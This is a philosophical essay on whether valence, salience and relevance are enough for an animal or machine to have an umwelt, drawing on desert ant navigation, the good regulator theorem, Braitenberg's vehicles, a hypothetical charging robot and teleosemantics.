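An egocentric map gives positions relative to its user's body ("the kitchen is behind me"), while a geocentric map gives them relative to fixed landmarks ("the kitchen is at the north end of the house"). When a woman turns round, the positions on her egocentric map change, but those on her geocentric map stay the same. She can move towards the kitchen knowing only that it is behind her, but to get there using a plan of the house, she also needs to know where she is standing and which way she is facing. If the kitchen is 20 m north of the front door and she is 5 m north of the door, the kitchen is 15 m north of her. If she is facing south, it is 15 m behind her.

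No amount of geocentric information, such as where places are on a map, can replace knowing where one is. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, the philosopher John Perry (1979) imagines two lost campers who trust the same guidebook and could mark all the same sentences in it as true, but still disagree about where they are.

Perry's best-known example happened to him. He followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, and the trail grew thicker each time he circled the counter. Eventually he realised that he was the shopper, and he stopped and rearranged the sack in his cart. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he had not believed "I am making a mess" until then.

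Perry argues that no description of himself could take the place of "I". The belief that John Perry is making a mess explains why he stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which brings "I" back. Even if he had thought of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi, he would still have had to believe that he was that philosopher. And if he had shaved and gone to a different supermarket but forgotten both, the description would have been false of him, while "I am making a mess" would still have been true. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) still maintains that some words are essential in the sense he meant in 1979.

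In *Thought without Representation* (1986), Perry argued that a self-centred map doesn't need anything like the word "I" in it. He imagined the people of Z-land, who never travel and never hear about the weather anywhere else. When they see rain, they think "it is raining" and act accordingly. Their thought concerns Z-land, because the weather in Z-land makes it true or false. But nothing in the thought stands for Z-land, and nothing needs to, since all the weather they learn about and act on is there.

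Similarly, a toad that sees a worm within reach does not need to represent whose reach it is, because its eyes pick up only what is in front of it and its tongue catches things only for itself. The shopper needed "I" because the trail of sugar could have come from someone else's sack. Mirrors, footprints and other people's remarks can also give information about someone else. An animal that learns about itself from such sources needs a way to connect what it learns with its own body. Other animals can manage without one, so a self-centred model does not require a self-representation.

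This conclusion has the drawback of making centres very common. Even the parking sensor has one as far as position goes, but the needs that make a wall relevant are the driver's. Although it has no map, *E. coli* is centred in both position and needs, because it registers concentrations at its own surface that affect its own growth.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

A world model represents how things are or will be, so it can guide action even when the stimulus is absent, whereas the stretch reflex works only while a muscle is lengthening. Because the model represents things, it can also be wrong, as when someone reaches in the dark for a light switch that an electrician has moved.

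*E. coli* falls just short of having a world model. It uses its few seconds of memory only to detect whether aspartate is increasing or decreasing. If someone rinsed the aspartate away, the cell would tumble more often, but it could not swim back to where the aspartate had been. *E. coli* does have functional valence, so having a world model is one candidate for the further condition that Downes left unnamed.

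The cyberneticians Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* that a brain that keeps its owner alive must learn by forming models of its environment. If they were right, any creature that regulates itself well would already have a model, so having one would not be an extra condition for that creature.

Their theorem concerns three variables. S is the state of the system that needs regulating, R is the regulator's response, and Z is the outcome, which S and R together determine. Conant and Ashby measure success by how predictable the outcome is, using its entropy:

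H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

The entropy of the outcomes, H(Z), is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it grows as the probabilities spread over more outcomes. An optimal regulator makes H(Z) as small as possible.

For example, suppose that the weather is cold, mild or hot with equal probability, and that a regulator can heat a room, cool it or do nothing. The right response always makes the room comfortable. If the regulator responds correctly on mild and hot days but on cold days heats or does nothing with equal probability, the room is comfortable five-sixths of the time and chilly the rest. The entropy of the room's state is then about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always heats on cold days, the entropy falls to zero.

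The proof generalises from this:

1. Suppose an optimal regulator, faced with the same state of the system, sometimes makes a response that leads to one outcome and sometimes makes a response that leads to another.
2. Make the response that leads to the more probable outcome more frequent, and the other less frequent. This makes the probabilities more unequal, which lowers the entropy.
3. But an optimal regulator already has the lowest possible entropy, so the supposition was false. For any given state, all the regulator's responses must lead to the same outcome.
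4. If the regulator still varies its response to some state, the variation makes no difference to the outcome. Keep one response for each state and drop the rest.

The response R of the simplest optimal regulator depends only on the state S of the system, so R = h(S) for some function h. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system. The title of their paper makes this claim about every good regulator, but they acknowledge that an equally successful regulator need not be a model if it is "unnecessarily complex", for example if it tosses coins to no effect.

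The good regulator theorem uses the word "model" in a strange way. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* points out that h, the function from states to responses, can give the same response to every state. If a cellar stays at 12 °C whatever the weather, as long as nobody turns on the heating, then a regulator that never does anything is optimal. Its response is a function of the weather only in the trivial sense that it is the same in all weather. The same explanation repeats Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that heats a room to 350 °F (about 177 °C) with near certainty. This thermostat does very well by the entropy measure. That measure depends only on how consistent the result is, not on whether it is good for anyone, so nothing in the theorem corresponds to valence.

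The theorem also assumes that the regulator's response can depend on the exact state of the system. Conant and Ashby allow the variables to include earlier events, so a regulator with memory can satisfy the theorem. A reflex that gives one fixed response to each stimulus can also satisfy it, so the theorem does not show that a good regulator needs anything it could use once the stimulus has gone.

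Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, note that artificial life researchers have built many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model. They prove a different theorem, which applies to an agent that senses and acts on an environment. An observer decides which combinations of agent state and environment state count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of good combinations that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it. The observer can then consistently interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment, which the agent updates as it senses more.

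A thermostat shows how little having a model of the world can involve. Suppose the temperature rises by 1 °C a minute with the heater on and falls by 1 °C a minute with it off, and the thermostat switches the heater on at 20 °C and off at 24 °C. Once the thermostat is running normally, at the end of each minute, after any switching, the room is between 20 and 23 °C if the heater is on and between 21 and 24 °C if it is off. An observer can therefore treat "heater on" at these times as the belief that the temperature is between 20 and 23 °C, and the belief will be true every time.

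Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent, and that the model may be trivial, as it is for agents that seem to have none. They add that the interpretation isn't arbitrary, because the agent's behaviour has to fit it. That seems right, but it also means that a thermostat and a person both have models in this sense. So neither theorem shows that an organism that keeps itself alive must have a model that works when the stimulus is absent. To find out whether an animal has one, we have to remove the stimulus and see what the animal does.

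### The desert ant's homeward vector

Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* are well suited to such an experiment. They forage alone for insects killed by the heat, and they lay no scent trails. An ant takes a winding path out, but when it finds food it runs straight home. Wehner, Michel and Antonsen (1996) explain in *Visual Navigation in Insects* that it does this by path integration. As it walks, it continually updates a record of its distance and direction from the nest.

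The ant gets its direction mainly from the pattern of polarised light in the sky. It estimates distance partly from how fast the ground appears to move beneath it. When researchers moved a pattern under a transparent floor while ants walked home, the ants misjudged how far they had gone. Ants that carried up to four times their own weight still measured distance correctly, so they do not measure it by effort. Ants also seem to count steps. In *The Ant Odometer*, Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf (2006) let ants walk to a feeder, then attached stilts to the legs of some and shortened the legs of others. On the way home, the ants on stilts ran too far and those with shortened legs stopped too soon.

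The ant does not need to remember its route. Let r be its distance from the nest and φ its direction from the nest. If it walks a short distance Δs at an angle δ to the line that runs from the nest through the ant, the totals change by

Δr = Δs cos δ

Δφ = (Δs sin δ) / r

For example, if an ant 10 m from its nest walks 10 cm directly away from it, r increases by 10 cm and φ stays the same. If the ant instead walks 10 cm at right angles to that direction, r hardly changes and φ changes by 0.1/10 = 0.01 radians, or about half a degree.

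Suppose an ant walks 3 m east and 4 m north, finds food, and is about to run home when an experimenter carries it 10 m further east. In the table, the first number in each pair is metres east and the second is metres north.

| Stage | True position relative to the nest | Stored homeward vector |
|---|---|---|
| At the nest | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| After walking 3 m east | (3, 0) | (−3, 0) |
| After walking 4 m north | (3, 4) | (−3, −4) |
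| After the experimenter moves it | (13, 4) | (−3, −4) |
| After running home | (10, 0) | (0, 0) |

The homeward vector is √(3² + 4²) = 5 m long. Carrying the ant doesn't change this vector, because the ant did not walk. The ant therefore runs 5 m south-west, which would have taken it from the food to the nest, and searches 10 m east of the real nest.

Real ants do much the same. Collett, Collett and Wehner (1999), in *Calibration of vector navigation in desert ants*, trained ants in Tunisia to walk along a 15 m channel to food. They took ants from the feeder to a flat, featureless test ground 70 m away, gave each a biscuit crumb and let it go. The 21 ants ran parallel to the channel in the homeward direction, with no sign that they had allowed for the move. They ran 11.1 m on average, about a quarter less than the length of the channel, and then began to search in spirals, as ants do when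 they expect to be near the nest. Ants also make systematic errors of direction if their outward route has a sharp bend, so real ants would not match my right-angled example exactly.

An ant on the test ground has no nest to see or smell, but the direction and length of its run fit a place that it cannot sense. Wehner and colleagues describe a good control showing that the run depends on the ant's stored vector and not on the test ground itself. They caught ants that had just got back to the nest, whose stored vector was therefore zero, and took them to ground without landmarks. These ants immediately started to search around the point of release and did not favour their earlier homeward direction.

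The ants can also use path integration to get back to food. Collett and colleagues removed the feeder and let ants leave the nest through a shorter channel, turned 38° from its old direction. When the ants came out onto open ground, they immediately turned towards where the food had been. To do this, an ant has to remember the feeder's position g and compare it with its own current position x, which gives the direction it needs, g − x. If the feeder was 15 m east of the nest and the ant comes out 3 m east and 2 m north of the nest, then g − x = (15, 0) − (3, 2) = (12, −2), so it should head east and slightly south.

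The ants' searches reflect how unreliable their totals are. Longer journeys build up more error, and *Uncertainty about nest position influences systematic search strategies in desert ants* reports that ants search more widely after longer trips.

The ant's homeward vector meets the conditions for a model because it stands for where the nest is, guides the ant when it cannot sense the nest, and can be wrong. It also supports the conclusion about centres, because nothing in the vector has to stand for the ant. The vector concerns the ant because only that ant's walking updates it and it guides only that ant's movements. Wehner and colleagues call this a "self-centred system of navigation", though the ant may well store its position relative to the nest rather than the nest's position relative to itself, which is a difference only of sign.

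But an ant with a homeward vector need not have a map of the desert. Ants also store an image of how the skyline looks from the nest, and move in whatever way makes the current view more like the stored one. Wehner and colleagues released ants up to 30 m from a nest in a small salt pan among shrubs, after resetting their vectors to zero, and they got home efficiently. They needn't have used a map, because ants from a different nest, in similar surroundings, also headed for the right place when released 15 m away, although they had never been there and so can't have had a map of it.

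Wehner and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence of geocentric maps in any insect. They also compared explanations in terms of mental representations to Ptolemy's epicycles, which described the planets' movements in detail but were not how the planets move. The comparison is a reasonable warning against crediting an ant with more than its behaviour requires, but their own explanation still needs a stored vector. The debate about maps continued for honeybees. Menzel and colleagues (2005), in *Honey bees navigate according to a map-like spatial memory*, used radar to follow bees they had moved, and found that the bees could fly home, or to a feeder, from places where their stored vector could not guide them. Cheung and colleagues (2014), in *Still no convincing evidence for cognitive map use by honeybees*, reject later evidence of the same kind. Whether or not honeybees have geocentric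 maps, an animal can have a self-centred model without one.

### Objects or effects on the body

The ant's vector represents only where one place is, which is not much of a model of the world. How much more an animal must represent to have such a model depends partly on whether it senses things in its surroundings or only their effects on its body.

The philosopher Kathleen Akins (1996), in *Of Sensory Systems and the "Aboutness" of Mental States*, argues against assuming that the senses exist to detect what the world is like. Her main example is the sense of temperature. Skin has separate receptors for warmth and cold. Their density varies across the body, and their response depends on how warm the skin already is and how fast its temperature is changing. So the same bowl of lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to one that has been in cold water.

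The skin's temperature sense measures temperature poorly. It makes more sense if its function is to register what a temperature means for a particular patch of skin, since a change that is harmless on one part of the body may be dangerous on another. Akins calls such senses "narcissistic". She thinks a creature could use them to control its behaviour very well without having any states about objects and their properties. We would then still need to explain how some creatures come to have such states.

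If Akins is right, sensing is self-centred from the start, and what matters to the body affects the signal from the beginning. This would support Mitchell's view that perception is full of value. It fits less well with his phrase "things in the environment", because a creature could have narcissistic senses without representing things at all.

Tyler Burge offers a test for when a creature does have states about things. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), he argues that perception begins with perceptual constancies, which are capacities to pick out the same property under very different stimulation. When a friend 1.7 m tall walks from 5 m away to 10 m away, her image on the retina shrinks by half, but she doesn't seem to shrink. Roughly, her height is the angle she takes up (in radians) multiplied by her distance:

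0.34 × 5 = 1.7

0.17 × 10 = 1.7

A visual system that combines the two gets the same answer at both distances. The friend's height stays the same, so the resulting state is about her height rather than the image in the eye. Burge thinks this is enough for a state to be about the surroundings, even without language or a concept of objects. Without constancies there is only what he calls sensory registration, in which a state reliably depends on a stimulus and is useful to the organism. *E. coli* registers aspartate in this way. Burge thinks many animals have perception, including some insects and spiders.

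Desert ants do fairly badly on this test when they match views. Wehner and colleagues trained ants to find a nest in the middle of three cylinders. When the researchers replaced these with cylinders twice as large and twice as far away, which made the same image on the eye, the ants still searched around the middle, though less precisely. When the researchers moved the original cylinders further apart, the ants no longer searched in the middle, as they would have if they had learned that the nest was between three cylinders. They seem to have stored how the scene looked from one spot rather than where objects of a certain size were. Ants that learned the image with one part of the eye also could not use it with another. Ants may still have some constancies, and insects can use the apparent movement of landmarks to tell near ones from distant ones. But an animal can have a model of where its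 nest is without having a model of a world of objects.

Akins and Burge disagree less than they seem to. The sense of temperature may be narcissistic while vision achieves constancy, and the same animal can have both. Constancy also doesn't depend on value. A camera that measures distance could calculate the friend's height without caring about her, and Burge does not claim that perception must be conscious. So constancy can explain how an animal perceives things, and narcissistic senses can explain how something matters to it, but an umwelt in Mitchell's sense requires the two to be combined.

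### A common space

Mitchell thinks they come together in the central system he describes in The Transmitter, a "common space" where the animal weighs up information from its senses and information about its internal state. How much an animal can put there depends on its brain as well as its senses. He says a lamprey cannot think about types of object because it has too few levels of processing to form categories, and a human baby cannot think about next week. He also limits a nematode to the here and now. The "now" seems slightly too strict, since Iino's nematodes remembered salt concentrations.

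An animal can weigh good against bad without representing space. The same worms weigh an attractive odour against a harmful barrier by adding up two signals in one neuron. But a single total carries no information about where anything is. Suppose an animal has berries worth +4 and a snake worth −6 on its left, and a pool worth +3 on its right. The total is +1, so its surroundings are good overall, but that gives it no reason to go one way rather than the other. If it adds up the values for each direction separately, it gets −2 for the left and +3 for the right, so it should go right. To add them up this way, it has to place all three on one map, even if it smelled the berries, heard the snake and saw the pool.

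To model the world around itself, an animal has to combine senses that use different coordinates. Vision locates things relative to the eyes, hearing relative to the head, and touch relative to a part of the body. When the eyes or head move, these coordinates shift relative to one another. The animal's own movements also shift the image on its retina, even when nothing around it has moved. In *Consciousness without a Cerebral Cortex*, the neuroscientist Björn Merker (2007) argues that the vertebrate brain solves this problem in the upper brainstem. An animal has to choose what to aim at, what to do and which need to serve, and each choice depends on the other two. Merker thinks the brain can best make these choices in one place, using a model of the body in its surroundings that corrects for the animal's own movements. He also thinks that having such a model, centred on the animal, amounts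 to being conscious in a basic way.

Part of Merker's evidence comes from cats. In the 1960s, James Sprague removed much of the visual cortex on one side of a cat's brain, and the cat stopped responding to anything on the opposite side of its view. When he then damaged the superior colliculus (part of the midbrain) on the other side of the brain, the cat began to respond again. So the midbrain can direct a cat towards things it sees even without the cortex that normally helps. Merker also describes children born with almost no cortex who smile, laugh and turn towards familiar people. Some have remnants of cortex, though he doubts that these work well enough to explain what the children do. The cats are good evidence about where the brain controls orienting. It is harder to draw conclusions about experience from either case, because we observe only behaviour, and whether such behaviour requires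 experience is the point in dispute.

Barron and Klein (2016), in *What Insects Can Tell Us about the Origins of Consciousness*, extend Merker's account to insects. They argue that structures in the insect brain, especially the central complex, work like the vertebrate midbrain, combining information about the insect's position, surroundings and internal state into one model that guides its movements. They conclude that insects probably have subjective experience, but do not extend this conclusion to nematodes. A hungry nematode moves about more, but Barron and Klein see no evidence that it heads for food it cannot currently sense, whereas hungry ants and bees return to places where they have found food before.

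There is good evidence that insects have such a model. Seelig and Jayaraman (2015), in *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, recorded from the central complex of fruit flies as they walked on a ball. A patch of activity moved round a ring-shaped structure as the fly turned, like the needle of a compass. It followed landmarks when there were some, and kept following the fly's turns in darkness. Desert ants also seem to combine different kinds of information, in their case what they see and a stored vector. When experimenters moved them to a place from which they could see the hill behind their nest, many headed in a direction between those of the hill and the vector.

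Critics have focused on the step from having a model to having experience. Key, Arlinghaus and Browman (2016), in *Insects cannot tell us anything about subjective experience or the origin of consciousness*, deny that anyone has shown the midbrain to be sufficient for experience even in vertebrates. If it is not sufficient, finding a similar structure in insects does not show that they have experience. Shelley Adamo, who studies insect behaviour, asks in the title of her reply whether Barron and Klein have explained consciousness or defined it. The question is fair, because a small robot with a compass, a step counter and a battery gauge could keep a model of the same general kind, and few people would take that alone as evidence that it feels anything. An ant still has a self-centred model of what it needs, and so an umwelt in the functional sense, even if Barron and Klein's argument about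 experience fails. To show that it has an umwelt in the experiential sense, they would need evidence beyond its navigation that having such a model feels like something to the ant.

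## The argument that the three features suffice, and the counterexamples

Neither Mitchell nor Downes (2025) gives an argument about whether valence, salience and relevance are enough for an umwelt. Mitchell's description of the umwelt as a self-centred map suggests one:

1. A system with valence, salience and relevance sorts its surroundings by how they matter to it.
2. Such a sorting is a self-centred map.
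3. A self-centred map that guides action is an umwelt.

So any system with the three features has an umwelt. This follows from the premises, since functional valence guides behaviour by definition, but only if "matter", "map" and "umwelt" keep the same meanings throughout. Most of the counterexamples depend on a change in the meaning of one of these words.

### The thermostat and its owner

A thermostat set to 20 °C turns the heating on below that temperature and off above it, so cold seems to have negative valence for the thermostat. But although a cold house is bad for its owner, the thermostat is no worse off at 5 °C than at 20 °C.

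The dial makes it even clearer that the needs involved are the owner's. If the owner turns it down to 10 °C before going on holiday, a temperature of 15 °C that was too cold in the morning is now warm enough, because the owner's plans have changed. By contrast, salt became attractive to Robinson and Berridge's rats because their own bodies seemed to be short of sodium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* notes that an artefact's function can be what its designer or user intended it to do. So the thermostat has a purpose, but somebody else gave it that purpose, as with Dennett's elevators.

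A defender of the first premise could reply that the thermostat has no valence, so the premise doesn't apply to it. This saves the premise only if valence is more than a role in guiding behaviour. Alternatively, the defender could say that temperature matters to the thermostat because it affects what the thermostat does, but in that sense heavy rain also matters to a river.

*The Natural Emergence of (Bio)Semiosic Phenomena* (van Hateren, 2015) argues that things really do matter to organisms, and not only in biologists' descriptions of them. On van Hateren's theory, an organism contains an internal version of its own fitness, meaning its expected rate of reproduction, which is connected to its actual fitness by a feedback loop. He thinks real goals and meaning emerge from that loop. Whether or not he is right, the theory identifies something the thermostat lacks, an internal state that tracks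 how well the thermostat itself is doing.

### Braitenberg's vehicles

The neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg described a series of imaginary machines in his 1984 book *Vehicles*. Smart (2020), in *Planet Braitenberg*, treats them as the basis for thought experiments about how much behaviour can come from simple controls and well-placed sensors. The simplest machine has one temperature sensor and one motor, which runs faster in warmer water. Emmeche (2001), in *Does a robot have an Umwelt?*, quotes Braitenberg's remark that someone who saw it swimming in a pond would call it restless, say it dislikes warm water, and think it was alive. It is also "quite stupid", because it cannot turn back to a cool spot it has overshot.

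The next vehicles have two light sensors at the front and two motors at the back. Suppose a light shines on the left, so that the left sensor receives more of it. If this sensor speeds up the left motor, the vehicle's left side moves ahead and the vehicle turns right, away from the light. If the wires cross, the right motor speeds up and the vehicle turns towards the light. Reversing the effect of light on the motors gives two more kinds:

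| Wiring | Light speeds the motor up | Light slows the motor down |
|---|---|---|
| Each sensor to the motor on its own side | Turns away ("fear") | Turns towards the light and stops facing it ("love") |
| Each sensor to the motor on the other side | Turns towards the light and hits it ("aggression") | Turns away and stops facing away from it ("explorer") |

Braitenberg chose the names knowing that the vehicles contain only what their designer put there. It is easy to read more into behaviour than the mechanism requires.

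These vehicles are not quite counterexamples to the argument. Light attracts or repels them, so they have functional valence, and a bright light generally affects them more than a dim one, which is salience in a loose sense. But they lack relevance, because light has no bearing on any need of theirs, and a vehicle that "loves" light behaves the same way whatever condition it is in.

### A robot that needs charging

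The neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter had already built machines with a need to recharge. In 1950, he described two mechanical tortoises, Elmer and Elsie, each with a light sensor, a touch sensor, two motors and two radio valves in place of a brain. According to Emmeche, they explored in the dark, steered towards moderate light and turned away from very bright light. Their kennel contained a lamp and a battery charger. A tortoise with a full battery approached the kennel from a distance but turned away from the glare at the entrance. As its battery ran down, the light sensor's signal weakened until the lamp no longer repelled the tortoise, which then went in and recharged.

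A simpler robot makes it possible to check each feature with numbers. It moves along a straight track with a charger at one end. The charger has a lamp and gives off heat that could damage the robot's battery. The robot's need is 1 minus its charge. The lamp's light has a strength of 0.5 and attracts the robot in proportion to its need. The heat has a strength of 0.4 and a fixed weight of 0.5, and it repels the robot. A microphone picks up sound, but sound has no effect on the motor. So

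net drive = 0.5 × need − 0.5 × 0.4

and the robot approaches the charger if the result is positive and retreats if it is negative.

| Charge | Need | Attraction of the light | Repulsion of the heat | Net drive | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.20 | +0.20 | Approaches |
| 60 per cent | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | Stays where it is |
| 90 per cent | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.15 | Retreats |

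This robot has all three features in the functional sense. The light has positive valence and the heat negative. Salience shifts between them, because the light determines what the robot does at 20 per cent charge and the heat does at 90 per cent, although neither has changed in strength. Sound is not relevant to any of the robot's needs, but the light is relevant to its need for charge and influences the robot less as it charges.

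But the robot has no model of its world. Suppose someone switches off the lamp while the robot is at 20 per cent charge and the charger is still working. The attraction falls from 0.40 to 0, the net drive becomes −0.20, and the robot backs away from the charger it needs. A desert ant in the same position would keep running towards its nest. The robot has a centre, because its sensors are on its own body and the need is for its own battery, but it has no state that represents where the charger is. If a map has to be a model that can guide action when the stimulus is absent, the second premise is false.

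A defender might use "map" more loosely, in the mathematical sense in which a function maps inputs to outputs. The robot would then have a map, because it maps light, heat and charge to a movement. But so would the thermostat and a doorbell, which makes the third premise hard to believe. The premise sounded plausible because "self-centred map" suggested something like a chart with the animal in the middle.

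Another objection is that the light may matter to the robot's owner rather than to the robot. The case for the robot is stronger than the case for the thermostat, because the robot stops working if it runs out of charge. But it would work as before if someone recharged it a year later, whereas feeding a starved bacterium would not revive it. This difference is important if things can matter only to a system that has a metabolism to maintain.

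### Three features in unconnected modules

A different machine makes trouble for the first premise. Three modules sit on one chassis, and none affects the others:

- An arm pulls back from acid and stays in contact with clean water.
- A camera turns towards whatever is moving fastest.
- A battery monitor picks up radio signals from nearby chargers and records which ones would fit the machine's socket.

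The arm provides valence, the camera salience and the battery monitor relevance. Suppose there is acid on the right, a charger on the left and a bird overhead. The arm pulls back, the camera follows the bird, and the battery monitor records the charger. The machine has all three features, but it does not sort its surroundings by how they matter to the machine, because nothing in it combines the results of the three parts.

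The natural reply is that the three features must belong to one system and work together to control it. That is reasonable, but it adds integration as a fourth condition. Mitchell describes something like this in The Transmitter, which he calls a "common space", but he does not include integration in his list of what an umwelt entails.

It is less clear how much integration a system needs. From the mid-1980s, Rodney Brooks and his group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed robots with no central reasoning module. Emmeche explains that in these designs each module does its own sensing and motor control, and the modules exchange very little information. The behaviour of the whole robot can emerge from their interactions. These robots meet the integration requirement only if it is enough for the modules to affect one another's behaviour, without a central place where everything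 comes together.

Bacteria seem to show integration in a quite simple form. Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, point out that the metabolic state of an *E. coli* cell keeps altering how chemotaxis works, so the same food signal can lead to different swimming. They add that chemotaxis looks like a straight chain from receptor to flagellum only because experimenters hold everything else constant. The charging robot is integrated too, since everything it responds to contributes to a single number. Requiring integration therefore rules out the machine with three modules but not the charging robot, which still has no map.

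### From a map to an umwelt

Suppose a system, like the ant, has a map that works when the stimulus is absent. Whether the map gives it an umwelt depends on what "umwelt" means.

On the detection reading, the third premise is true provided the system uses its senses to keep the map up to date, because it must then be able to tell some states of the world apart. (The argument doesn't cover a clockwork toy that follows a route cut into a rotating drum without sensing anything. The toy would have no umwelt on this reading, but it doesn't sort its surroundings either.) On the functional reading, the third premise is true as long as the things on the map matter to the system. The first premise was supposed to guarantee this, so the dispute about the thermostat comes up again.

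The third premise is most doubtful on the experiential reading, which Emmeche uses. He sets out two opposing answers to whether a robot can have an umwelt. The first is that an umwelt requires only a functional cycle. On this view, Elmer had an umwelt because it had a functional cycle, and there was something it was like to be Elmer.

Emmeche replies that this would also give an umwelt to the governor of a steam engine. A flywheel drives the governor, which cuts the fuel when the wheel turns too fast, so that the wheel slows down. This has the form of Uexküll's cycle, and it would seem absurd to say that the governor experiences a world. The example is a good objection to the claim that a functional cycle is enough, but it doesn't refute the third premise, because a governor has no map. Merker could agree with Emmeche about the governor and still hold that a centred model of the world is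 enough for basic consciousness.

According to the other answer, only a living organism can have an umwelt, because it is already an active subject before any signals pass through it. Critics object that people who give this answer attribute a hidden capacity to organisms and then conclude that robots lack it. Emmeche concedes that the objection is fair "in a sense", but says it assumes that science may use only criteria an outsider can observe.

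He also has an argument that doesn't depend on intuition. We credit other animals with experience by analogy with ourselves, and biology supports the analogy because bird and human brains have a common evolutionary origin. A robot has no such ancestry, so we can't extend the inference to it, however lifelike its behaviour. This seems right, but it shows only that we lack one good reason to think a robot has experiences, not that it doesn't have them.

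### Does neural activity have to be about anything?

Most of Downes's reply concerns a different sentence, in which Mitchell says the basic premise of neuroscience is that patterns of neural activity are about something. Downes thinks neuroscience, like physics and chemistry, doesn't need "aboutness". He thinks the need arises only when someone tries to get from neural events to cognitive ones, a leap he considers unjustified. A map has to be a map of something, so if neural activity isn't about anything, the second premise fails for animals as well as robots.

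Two of his other posts help to explain this doubt. In one, Downes discusses a paper that treats a dog eating meat as a kind of reaction, and he denies that reactions can be described in terms of beliefs and desires in the way they can be described physically. In the other, *The Recognition Factor* (Downes, 2007), he argues that a pattern has meaning only if a perceiver recognises it. He was discussing knowledge in networks, but the same principle would raise the question of who recognises the patterns in an ant's brain.

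The problem of original content, as philosophers call it, is to explain how a brain state could have meaning of its own. *Situated Neural Representations* illustrates it with the word "burro", which means butter in Italian and donkey in Spanish. The sounds are the same, so the meaning must come from the people who use them. If brain states got their meaning from something else that already had meaning, that thing would need a source of meaning too, and so on without end. Some state must therefore have meaning of its own, and there is no consensus on how a brain state could.

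Teleosemantics is one attempt to explain this. It derives what a state is about from its biological function, usually understood as the effect for which natural selection favoured it. The heart's function is to pump blood, because pumping blood helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. A diseased heart that can't pump still has this function, which is why we can call it defective.

On a simple version of the theory, a brain state is about cats if its function is to occur in response to cats. Suppose someone mistakes crumpled paper blowing down the street for a cat. Paper caused the state, but the state's function is still to respond to cats, so it represents the paper wrongly. If a state were about whatever caused it, it could never be wrong. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, counts the ability to explain error as one advantage of such theories.

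But it is often unclear what a state has the function of responding to. A frog snaps at flies, and also at small pellets that move in the same way. Its brain state might be about flies, food or small dark moving things, which usually went together where its ancestors lived. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga calls this indeterminacy one of the most prominent objections to naturalistic theories of content. He argues that existing solutions fail and offers his own version of teleosemantics. The problem matters for the umwelt because it leaves unclear whether the frog's world contains food or just dark specks, and whether the tick's contains mammals or just butyric acid.

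The other well-known objection is Swampman. Lightning strikes a swamp, and by coincidence the molecules form an exact duplicate of the philosopher Donald Davidson. Swampman walks and talks like Davidson, but he has no history of evolution or learning. According to teleosemantics, his brain states therefore have no functions, and he has no thoughts about anything. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of colleagues who favour naturalistic explanations, which found that this case was the main thing that stopped them accepting teleosemantics.

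A tick assembled by lightning would raise the same problem for an umwelt. She would drop at the smell of butyric acid, feed and lay eggs like any other tick. If an umwelt requires states that are about things, and only history can make them so, she would have no umwelt, while an identical tick with an ordinary history would have one. That is a serious drawback for a concept that is supposed to describe how an animal lives now.

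Mitchell's own account of meaning also relies on history. Potter and Mitchell argue that a food chemical means something good to a bacterium because moving towards it helped its ancestors to survive. In simple organisms, a signal has meaning because it is linked directly to a useful action. In more complex animals, layers of processing came between perception and action, so patterns of activity could stand for things and combine in new ways before the animal acted.

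Potter and Mitchell also try to show that meaning has effects. Many neurons fire when enough input arrives within a short time, and ignore most of the detail. Different arrangements of input can therefore have the same effect, so the cause is the overall pattern rather than its exact physical make-up. They argue that evolution or learning set up the receiving neurons to respond to that pattern because it corresponded to something useful. They conclude that neural patterns have causal power "solely by virtue of what they mean".

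The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience* distinguishes what triggers a response from what set the system up to respond that way. It describes experiments in which researchers use light to activate neurons in a rodent's central amygdala and the animal freezes. This identifies a trigger for freezing, but we also need to know about the animal's past, and its ancestors', to understand why those neurons produce freezing rather than feeding.

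This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the trigger is the whole explanation, but "solely" goes too far. History explains how the neurons came to respond as they do, but neurons without that history would work in the same way, as Swampman's do. Downes could accept the whole history and still say that calling the pattern "about" something adds nothing to our account of what happens next. He could also point out that having a function is different from being about something, since a heart has a function but isn't about blood.

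The displaced ant is the better reply to Downes. A description of every physical event from its release to the end of its run is possible in principle, but would leave out that the ant was running to where the nest would have been if nobody had moved the ant, and that it was therefore wrong. To explain either fact, we have to treat the ant's stored vector as being about the nest's position. Downes may be right that much of neuroscience can do without aboutness, but it is hard to see how the study of navigation could.

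Even if he were right about all of neuroscience, animals would still have umwelten on the detection reading, which doesn't require any state to be about anything. Teleosemantics also doesn't restrict meaning to living things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the selection behind a function must not depend on anyone's intentions, but that some versions of the theory appeal to learning or conditioning instead of evolution. The charging robot has no history of evolution or learning, so any meaning its signals have comes from its designer.

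### Too cheap or already a subject

These cases suggest a dilemma for anyone who thinks the three features are sufficient. If we define the features by their function, they are too easy to have, since even a robot controlled by one line of arithmetic has them. If we define them as felt concern, so that things feel good or bad, hold the attention and seem to bear on one's needs, they may be sufficient, but only because felt concern already requires a subject, which is what we hoped the features would explain.

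The first half of the dilemma, that the functional features are easy to have, is an objection only if an umwelt must be hard to have. Someone who holds the functional reading can say that the charging robot has a very poor umwelt, much as Uexküll said of the tick. But they can't then use that umwelt as evidence that the robot experiences anything. That inference would need a further premise, that such features always come with experience, and the bacterium and the charging robot give us no reason to believe it.

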